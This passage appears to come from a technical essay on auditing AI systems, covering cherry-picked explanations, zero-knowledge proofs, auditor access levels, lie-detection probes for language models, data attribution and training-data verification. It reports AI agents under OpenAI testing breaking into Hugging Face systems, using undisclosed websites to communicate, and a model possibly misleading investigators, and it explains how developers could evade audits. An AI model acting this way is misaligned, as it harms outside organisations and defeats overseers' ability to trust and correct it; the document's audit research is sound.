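If the explanation method is not fixed, an auditor might try to find out whether the company picked a convenient explanation. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a lender who tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender had stated a preference for explanations that change fewer features, so it should have given her the second explanation, which changes only one. They define a counterfactual explanation as cherry-picked if the provider's models and methods could have produced a higher-ranked one.

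They tested detection on a random forest that predicts incomes, with a provider who avoided any counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status. The results depended on what the auditor knew:

- With the full code, the seeds and a ranking by closeness, the auditor repeated the procedure for ten people and found that some of the reported explanations were not the closest. With a ranking by the number of changed features, the first ten people revealed nothing, but eight of the first 100 did.
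- Without the seeds, chance variation hid the selection. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better.
- With only the explanations, detection was infeasible in practice. There is an exception if the company claims to use a simple model, such as a linear one, and its explanations imply behaviour too complex for that model.

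If 8% of cases reveal the selection, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of missing it. Someone investigating a single crash may have only one explanation to check, but if they have the software, they could request explanations for many other inputs.

Reproducing an explanation exactly shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The company may have tried twenty other seeds or methods first without disclosing them. An auditor who has the software can avoid this problem by generating the counterfactuals independently.

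### Proving that the company followed the agreed method

Companies often refuse to hand over the model because it is confidential, which lets them use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or replace the model after the audit. For fairness audits, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) prove in *Fairness Auditing* that using more test cases reduces a company's room to deploy a different model afterwards, but that an auditor with a limited budget generally can't eliminate it.

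Cryptography offers two tools for auditing a company that the auditor doesn't trust. A commitment is a short string that the company computes from its model and publishes. The string does not reveal the model, but the company can't later produce a different model that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes a citizen who qualifies for a benefit by proving that their income is below $30,000, without disclosing the amount.

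Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply both tools to LIME. (Chhavi Yadav and Kamalika Chaudhuri also worked on XAudit.) The procedure has four steps:

1. The company commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and the parameters of LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The customer or auditor sends an input and a second random number. The two numbers together determine which variations of the input LIME will use, so neither side can choose them.
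3. The company returns the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the choice of variations, the model's output for each one and the calculation of the LIME weights.
4. The recipient checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the model.

To save time, the proof shows only that the reported LIME weights are close enough to the best ones, rather than repeating the search for them.

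For small neural networks with 14 to 23 inputs and 300 variations per explanation, the company needed at most about a minute and a half to generate a proof. Checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. Converting the models to the number format the proof system requires reduced accuracy by about 1%. These networks had only two layers of 16 units, so the times give little indication of how long a proof would take for a network that processes camera images.

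Yadav and colleagues also adapted a version of LIME that first looks for a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model around that input. For the speed rule, it would move from 72 mph to about 65 mph, where the effect of speed is visible. Proofs for this version took almost five minutes.

### What such a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the company computed the explanation as agreed, on the model it had committed to, but not that the explanation is faithful. A company could prove that LIME with a 2 mph spread gives speed a weight of −0.0004 per mph, and a reader could still wrongly conclude that speed was irrelevant. Yadav and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate condition and distinguish it from the disputed measures of it.

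Even a correctly computed explanation may tell an auditor little about the model's other decisions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could decide on other random cases, beyond what the decision itself reveals. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because trees that behave very differently elsewhere can have the same SHAP values for the case being explained. SHAP values become informative if the auditor knows the tree's maximum depth, and gradients become informative if there are limits on how steep the model is and how quickly its slope changes. A company that wants auditors to rely on its explanations should therefore also supply evidence that its model is simple or stable. An anchor without exceptions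 is informative even for very deep trees, because it fixes the decision throughout a region.

ExpProof also doesn't detect whether developers trained a model to produce misleading explanations. Yadav and colleagues point to proofs of training for this problem, which show that the model came from a particular training procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Someone would still have to judge whether the training procedure and the data were acceptable.

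*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares zero-knowledge proofs to predictions without explanations, because the proofs convince people without helping them understand anything. This is less of a problem for ExpProof, since the recipient gets the LIME explanation along with the proof. But the proof still can't compensate for a poor explanation.

If the criterion concerns behaviour, it may be more useful to prove the result of a test. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies audits in which the model's owner does extra work to prove the result to the auditor. The owner has a reason to do this if it needs a certificate to sell the model, and under some assumptions several auditors can reuse the work. The guarantees require the owner to settle on one model before the audit, so a commitment would be useful here too.

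These proofs don't show that a system is safe, because a company can commit to a dangerous model and explain it correctly. After a car crash, investigators would also have to establish that the committed model was the one installed and that the input in the proof was what the sensors delivered before the crash. The Philadelphia car stored some of that information. The San Antonio car's module stored nothing about the crash, so Ford would have had no verified input to start a proof from.

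## How much access does an auditor need?

A cryptographic proof that a company ran an agreed calculation doesn't help an auditor find faults that nobody considered when agreeing on the calculation. To find those, the auditor has to examine the system, and companies and auditors often disagree about how closely.

Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum because tests show how the system behaves, work for any type of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more. The two positions are compatible because Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs stronger access.

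### What tests alone can't establish

A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't show there are none without further assumptions. The auditor has to guess which inputs are worth trying, and Casper and colleagues point out that typical test sets reliably miss some failures. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can't study its parts separately. Suppose an auditor drove a Mach-E at 72 mph toward a stationary car and the Mach-E didn't brake. The auditor would see one failure, even though emergency braking and cruise control could each have failed to respond for a different reason. Fixing one fault might leave the other in place.

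White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. With the model's gradients, an auditor can calculate which change to an input pushes the output furthest towards a failure, instead of trying changes at random. In a car, for example, the auditor could compute the smallest change to a camera image that makes the detector miss a stopped vehicle. That change might never occur on a road, so the auditor would still have to show that something like glare or a dirty lens can produce it.

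Internals can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal values whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could similarly check whether a driver monitor's internal values differ between someone watching the road and someone looking at a phone held in front of it. If they don't, adjusting the monitor's alarm threshold won't separate the two cases. This test can miss a real difference if the classifier is poor.

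Outside-the-box access lets an auditor examine the choices people made. Internal test reports show which situations the developer never tested and how it responded to the problems it found. Design documents help trace a fault to a decision, such as Ford's 65 mph rule.

### Trading one resource for another

Casper and colleagues survey techniques but don't measure how much an audit improves with each level of access. Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen (of Cen and Alur) and Daniel Ho did so in November 2026, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

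One study varies an auditor's access, data and compute together. The lowest level of access gives only the model's final output. The next adds its raw score, and the third adds its hidden layers, the intermediate values that a neural network computes between input and output. Data is the number of queries or recorded replies. Compute is the size of the probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. For every combination of the three, the study trains probes on examples with known answers and tests them on new ones.

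The results can be plotted as a contour map of audit quality, with access on one axis and the number of queries on the other. Each contour joins combinations of access and queries that give the same quality. If a contour runs from little access and many queries to much access and few queries, the auditor can trade one for the other, and the contour shows how many queries a given increase in access replaces. If the contours run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

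These maps show what particular probes achieved, so a better method might need less access. They also show only the best of 64 runs for each combination, which somewhat overstates what an auditor could achieve in practice, because the auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

### Fairness gaps and altered responses

In the first task, the probe estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small, five-input classifiers on synthetic data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries.

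More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Full access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

Sample size explains most of this. The gap is the difference between two groups' average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, but the difficulty is getting enough of them. Simply comparing the averages gives a standard error of up to 0.1 with 50 queries per group, and up to 0.01 with 5,000.

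The second task is to detect when a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Here Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers, again with five inputs. They chose a substitute input that reversed the decision but gave a similar level of confidence.

With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe did no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and probe size made little difference except for the smallest probes.

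These gains bring the average AUC to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. The value of access also depended on how careful the deceiver was. In an earlier version of the experiment, the substitute was the closest input with the opposite decision. Such inputs lie near the decision boundary, so the raw score alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly.

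"Access" in this experiment means that the developer reports the model's internal values. An auditor who has the model can run the original input and compare the results without a probe. An auditor with any doubt about the company's honesty therefore has good reason to ask for a working copy of the software.

### Lies by language models

The third task tests whether a probe can detect lies in the replies of four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe is trained on between 100 and 3,000 recorded replies labelled as honest or not. In the main test, the model received hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive.

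The first hidden layer the auditor could see added 0.13 to the AUC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The averages for the largest probe show how the exchange rate between data and access varies from model to model:

| Model | 100 replies, word probabilities | 3,000 replies, word probabilities | 100 replies, one hidden layer | 3,000 replies, one hidden layer |
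|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

For Gemma, seeing a hidden layer helped about as much as having 30 times as much data. For Mistral, it helped about as much as having ten times as much, since 1,000 replies without it gave a score of 0.856. For Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 replies without the hidden layer couldn't match the result with it. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Mistral would therefore underestimate how much access an auditor of Qwen needs.

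The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With all the data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models gave wrong answers to users who stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. More training data usually made results on unseen kinds of lies slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes became too specialised because they were partly detecting the instruction to lie, which the hidden layers may reflect.

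This result may be the most relevant to safety because an auditor can train a detector on known faults and get excellent scores, but the next accident may involve a different fault.

### From five inputs to a car

A classifier with five inputs has no sensors, driver or sequence of decisions, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a car. They don't show that 100 queries are enough to check a braking system. The results that follow from the structure of the task are more likely to carry over. A yes-or-no answer can't reveal which input produced it, whether it comes from a toy model or a car's emergency-braking software. And if the criterion is an average over outputs, such as how often the car brakes unnecessarily, an auditor mostly needs more tests.

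When failures are rare, access to internal values might reduce the number of tests an auditor needs, from roughly 3 million random tests for a one-in-a-million failure, because those values can reveal near misses. For example, a car that brakes at exactly the required confidence of 5 came close to not braking, which its output doesn't show. This only works if confidence falls before the system fails, and in Philadelphia it stayed at 0.

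Repeating the experiment for cars would also be difficult. Goyal and colleagues needed full access and more than a thousand models with known answers, and there aren't a thousand braking systems with known faults. A manufacturer or a regulator's laboratory could introduce faults into simulated braking systems, but this would mainly show how well the method finds faults of that kind. The experiments also leave out model weights, training data, documents, logs and the length of the audit, all of which can matter a great deal in an accident investigation.

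### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues present the outside investigation of the incident as an example of limited authority. By their account, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

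The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), confirm all of this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but some of the limits look milder in their account. They belong to METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. The investigation was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so its own researchers couldn't query it either. Wijk and colleagues read raw records of the agents' reasoning, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, though they couldn't retrieve it themselves. They also say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

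So they lacked what Cen and Alur consider the minimum for an audit, but they had a lot of other evidence. That evidence was suitable for reconstructing what the agents had done. It would not have been enough to determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which requires running the model.

The agreement excluded that question anyway, along with whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated. The question about a pattern turned out to matter. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, summarising a Reuters report, six other sets of investigators found that agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate during a test.

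OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the work "an independent investigation of model alignment issues" and doesn't mention these limits. It also says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate OpenAI's own findings. Goyal and colleagues' phrase "sole external investigation" is accurate only if it excludes advisers to the company's inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the outside analysis and limited it to July 7–13. The investigators give June 26 as the formal start, but nearly all their data came from July 7 or later.

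The way they handled incomplete evidence is worth copying. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they got a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete the evidence was, they drew 100 random messages that agents had sent and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of cars could pick random crash reports and ask the manufacturer for the matching logs.

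OpenAI provided plenty of computing power, and the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits. Nobody could read so much material in six days, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues took some time to find several errors in its analysis, and they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

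The investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. Casper and colleagues want all auditors to disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the result. The investigators did so here because OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the terms.

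### Secrecy and safeguards

Companies object that access could expose trade secrets, personal data or security weaknesses. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as input-output audits, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The fairness experiment gives Google's claim some support for one kind of question, but the experiment on altered responses is evidence against it as a general rule.

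Trade secrets are mainly a reason to restrict copying and publication. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. Readers can't check the paraphrases, but the investigators had seen the originals.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

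- Structured interfaces. The auditor sends an analysis to the company's servers, which run it on the model and return the results without releasing the parameters. The auditor can first develop the analysis on a mock model with mock data.
- Secure facilities. The auditor works on the company's premises with full access. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
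- Confidentiality duties. Financial auditors have contracts, training and conflict-of-interest rules that limit what they can do with a client's information. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make auditors no riskier than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Giving auditors access through an interface leaves the company in control of the servers, so it could alter the responses. Interfaces are also hard to design, because some results that look harmless could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting a company challenge a specific request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. Secure facilities avoid many of these problems, but they are expensive and require the auditor to be there in person.

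Personal data needs separate safeguards, because an auditor's duty of confidentiality to a carmaker does little to protect the drivers filmed by the carmaker's cameras. To test how the monitor behaves, the auditor can use consenting test drivers, as the NTSB did with its phone test. An investigation of a real crash may need the original images, which the auditor could view on site, taking away only the findings.

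For cars and power grids, the most serious objection is security, since an attacker could use a collection of images that make a car overlook obstacles. But refusing auditors access doesn't keep attackers out. Casper and colleagues note that many attacks on closed models are first developed as white-box attacks on an open model and then tried on the closed one. It is safer to let auditors search for failures on site and delay publication until the company has fixed what they find.

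Companies may also refuse access because it can reveal poor performance or careless risk management and so lead to legal liability, though they are less likely to state this reason. When a company refuses, the auditor should therefore ask which specific item it wants to withhold and what harm it fears. If the concern is real and no safeguard is adequate, the company could offer something else, such as more simulator time. Extra simulator time is a reasonable substitute when the auditor is estimating how often a car brakes unnecessarily, but not when checking whether the company has altered its test results.

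## How can training data be examined?

A trained network gets most of its behaviour from examples, so an auditor with outside-the-box access will want to see them. If a carmaker trains a network to detect stationary vehicles in camera images, the auditor needs to know where the images came from, who labelled them, whether they cover the operating domain and what is missing. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants similar questions about how they selected, labelled and protected their data. The auditor also needs evidence from the training run that the carmaker trained the network on these images.

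### Datasheets, lineage records and hashes

A datasheet is a document that explains why someone collected a dataset, what it contains, how people gathered and labelled it, and which uses it suits. A lineage record lists every step between the raw recordings and the final dataset, with the version of the script that performed each one. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the program will produce a different string.

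If the lineage record mentions a filter that removes blurred images, the auditor can ask how many of the removed images showed rain. The auditor can also rerun the filter on the raw recordings and compare the hash of the output with the recorded one. A match confirms that step of the record, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the filtered data.

Labels need a separate check. An auditor who relabels 299 randomly chosen images and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, by the same arithmetic as for random testing. If nearly all the images show daylight, this result provides little evidence about the labels on night images, so the auditor should sample those separately.

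### What EASA and the AI Act require

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA makes data management part of learning assurance. The applicant first writes down requirements for the data, including its origin, accuracy, labelling, traceability and protection against corruption. Seven objectives then follow the data through development:

- DM-01: collect data that fits the operating domain.
- DM-02: make sure the labels meet the requirements.
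- DM-03 to DM-05: define and document how the data is prepared, cleaned and transformed.
- DM-06: divide it into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions during development, and a test set.
- DM-07: verify the data throughout.

For safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data point with the training or validation sets. This is a weak condition for video, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture. An auditor should check that the developer kept all frames from the same drive in one set.

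*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, adds an independent verification of data and learning to check that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data matches the requirements.

For data from outside sources, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage, such as the purchase of a dataset, as the origin, if the applicant explains how the source managed the data before then. This is practical, but an auditor may then be unable to trace a labelling mistake made before the purchase.

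Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Standard Intelligence's *Data governance*, a compliance guide, stresses that developers have to build these requirements into their data pipeline and can't just document them afterwards. Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, which include datasheets on the training data. These should cover the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how people labelled and cleaned it. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, both provisions take effect later and affect aircraft only through aviation rules.

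Article 10 gives no figure for "sufficiently representative", and EASA leaves many thresholds to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* (2026) also finds no regulatory guidance on tools and methods for meeting the objectives on a machine-learning component's operating domain. An auditor therefore has to choose a criterion, such as a minimum number of images for each driving condition.

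### Looking for empty cells

One method EASA suggests is to divide the operating domain into cells and count the data points in each. The invented figures below are for images of stationary vehicles in a training set.

| Conditions | Up to 45 mph | 46 to 65 mph | Over 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 5,200 | 3,900 | 1,100 |
| Day, rain | 1,400 | 800 | 150 |
| Night, dry | 1,700 | 600 | 0 |
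| Night, rain | 300 | 0 | 0 |

A datasheet could accurately report 2,600 images taken at night and 1,250 taken from a car traveling above 65 mph. But no image shows a stationary vehicle, at night, from a car traveling above 65 mph, which was the combination in the Philadelphia crash.

The carmaker could fill the empty cells with images from a test track or a simulator, or narrow the operating domain so that drivers can't use the hands-free mode in those conditions. EASA allows synthetic data but prefers that the test set come from real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate.

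The method becomes difficult when many conditions matter. Ten conditions with four ranges each produce 1,048,576 cells, and the 15,150 images in the table could fill at most 1.4% of them. Somebody has to choose the conditions, and the table can't show gaps in any they leave out. EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify every possible image background, and that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement. A full cell can also be misleading, because all 600 images in it might come from one drive past the same parked lorry.

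EASA distinguishes completeness from representativeness, which means that the data follows the right distribution. The two can conflict. If one frame in 100,000 shows a stationary car at night while the recording vehicle is travelling above 65 mph, a representative set of a million frames contains about ten such frames. That is too few for a safety audit, so the developer should include more of these cases than drivers normally encounter, and record that it did so.

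### Tracing a decision to training examples

After a failure, an investigator may want to start from the decision and find the examples that led to it. One way to make this precise is to ask how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without a certain example. Retraining once for every example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the change with influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

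I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the case to explain, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with the model's weights. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Dividing I by the number of examples n gives the estimated change in the loss on z′ from removing z.

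The mean of a few numbers is about the simplest trained model there is. Take the data 2, 4, 4 and 10, and choose the single weight θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)². The answer is the mean, 5. At that point the gradient for the example 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and H is 1. The estimated effect on θ of removing the 10 is

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z) = ¼ × (−5) = −1.25

The mean of the other three numbers is 3.33, so the true change is −1.67. The formula calculates the effect of giving the 10 slightly less weight and extends it in a straight line to zero weight. But each further reduction in weight moves the mean more than the last, so the formula underestimates the change. With thousands of examples, this error would be tiny.

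If the case to explain is the value 3, its loss is ½(5 − 3)² = 2 and its gradient is 2, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes the loss by 2 × (−1.25) = −2.5. That would make the loss −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error. The loss actually falls to about 0.06. The formula still ranks the four examples correctly, with the 10 as the most harmful and the 2 as the most helpful. Investigators mostly use influence functions for such rankings.

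### How accurate the approximations are

For a neural network, the formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian is also enormous, with 10¹⁶ entries for a network with 100 million weights.

Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian. GradSim ignores curvature and compares the gradients directly, TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients, and K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer with smaller matrices. To test these methods, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one language model on a full training set and another on the same set without the sentences that had a certain property. They then took cases that only the first model got right and checked whether the methods found the sentences responsible.

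In the largest of these models trained on general text, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property being searched for when that property was a construction like "There are few cars". The best result was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", although an ordinary keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the sentences without the property were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". An investigator could use such a list for ideas, but it would be poor evidence that a particular example caused a decision.

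Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model fictitious facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK, an older attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. It found almost none when the training data also included documents that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Driving data is full of near-repeats, so attribution methods may have similar trouble with it.

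Much of the problem came from the loss function. With the usual loss, the gradient for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99 for the word that states it, that word's gradient is only 1% of what it would be with the loss that Yu and colleagues recommend. When they used this loss and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

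Neither experiment involved images or a safety-critical system. A company also has some freedom in choosing the method, as it does with feature attributions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim about the data and ignore negative results from other methods.

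### Working backwards through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact influence function for a given training run, without approximating the Hessian. It starts from the finished model's output and works backward through the run. At each step, it calculates how a slightly different weight for each training example would have affected that output, and it adds up these effects.

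They tested it by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the new losses with the predicted ones. For a small image classifier the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions become less accurate when more data is removed, for example 20%.

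Explaining a single output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That would be impractical for a bank with thousands of refusals to explain, but an accident investigator may have only one decision to explain. The investigator would need the original data, its order, the starting weights and the training code, all of which the developer must have kept. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weight given to a training example have well-behaved effects. Many standard procedures aren't smooth without modification.

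If the investigator already suspects a group of images, retraining the model once without them takes less computation than using MAGIC. MAGIC is more useful when nobody suspects a particular group yet.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed when there are many outputs to explain. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of several outputs, so a few well-chosen combinations can approximate the influences on all of them. Of the paper's two algorithms, MAGE is better for identifying the examples behind the outputs, and SPELL is better for predicting what happens when examples are removed. Both beat the alternatives in tests on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, which is much smaller than current language models.

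In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from the generated text. They briefly adjust the model towards the text and away from it, then check which training samples' losses change. They still call finding the most influential data a fundamental open problem.

### Matching text to the training data

For language models with open training data, an auditor can search the data for the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a response and the training data of the open OLMo models, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase like a word in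 a dictionary. Tracing a response takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

Suppose a maintenance assistant gives a mechanic the wrong torque for a bolt. Searching the training data for a match could show that it contained the wrong figure, perhaps in a manual for another aircraft. A match wouldn't show that the model got the figure from that manual, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes. The absence of a match also proves little, because small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables.

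### Checking which data the developer used

All these methods assume that the auditor has the real training data. A developer could hand over a clean dataset and leave out the one it would rather not show. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check. The developer submits the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The auditor then carries out four checks:

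1. Recompute the random seed. The developer has to derive it from hashes of the dataset, and it determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
2. Test for recent memories. A model does unusually well on data it has just seen. For each checkpoint, the auditor subtracts the model's loss on the latest training examples from its average loss on held-out data. If the developer made up the checkpoint, the usual peak will be missing.
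3. Look for jumps. An unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints may be a sign of undisclosed data.
4. Retrain suspicious segments. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Hardware noise rules out an exact match.

In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters and saved 18 checkpoints. Their tests detected transcripts that joined two training runs and transcripts with invented checkpoints in between. When they secretly added 5% computer code to the text in a single segment, the jump in the weights revealed the addition. The memory test missed it because an auditor can't run that test on undisclosed data.

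The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute if the auditor samples 1% of the data, not counting retraining. If only one of the 18 segments contains hidden data and leaves no visible jump, an auditor who retrains three at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it.

The auditor needs access to the data, weights and code, and hardware suitable for retraining. The developer also has to set up the seed before training, so an investigator can't add this protection after a crash. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions generate the data, and it may need changes for image models that see the same pictures many times. Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristic. The tests don't detect small additions of data, which could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

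*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests membership inference as another approach. This method tries to determine from a model's outputs whether a certain example was in the training data, so it needs only black-box access. It could help an auditor who suspects that the developer trained on the test set. However, the paper lists robust verification, including proof that a developer did not use certain data, as future research. ZKBoost's proofs of training can keep the data confidential, but they don't cover neural networks.

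### Good data and the wrong rule

Suppose the carmaker passes every check: the records are complete, no cell is empty, and the network really did learn from this data. The network may still perform much worse on the road than in training. EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse. One classical bound states that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap between the error in training and the error in operation is less than

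√( ( d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / N )

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is. Let d be a million, which is modest for an image network, and δ be 0.05. With 10 million images, the bound allows the error rate to be 55 percentage points higher in operation. Reducing this to one point would take about 124 billion images.

EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. Applicants can get tighter bounds from a separate test set, but these hold only if the mix of situations in operation matches the mix in the test set.

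The test set can also share a flaw with the training set. Suppose every stationary car photographed at night had its hazard lights on, because the people who staged the scenes followed their company's safety rules. The labels would be correct and every cell in the table would be full, but the network could learn to detect either stationary cars or flashing lights, since both rules would fit the data perfectly. The COVID-19 networks that relied on X-ray markers had also found a rule that fitted their data.

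Tracing a decision back to the training images would probably not reveal which rule the network had learned, since the most influential images would show stationary cars with flashing lights under either rule. Testing the network on a few pictures of unlit cars could reveal the rule, but somebody would have to think of taking them.

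## How can the decision logic be examined directly?

If an auditor could read the rule a network had learned, they would see flashing lights in it, and nobody would need to think of photographing unlit cars. People have tried to get closer to this in four ways: building models that people can read, using software to prove statements about less readable models, searching a model's internal values for signs of what it has learned, and having some models write out reasons for their own answers.

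### Models that people can read

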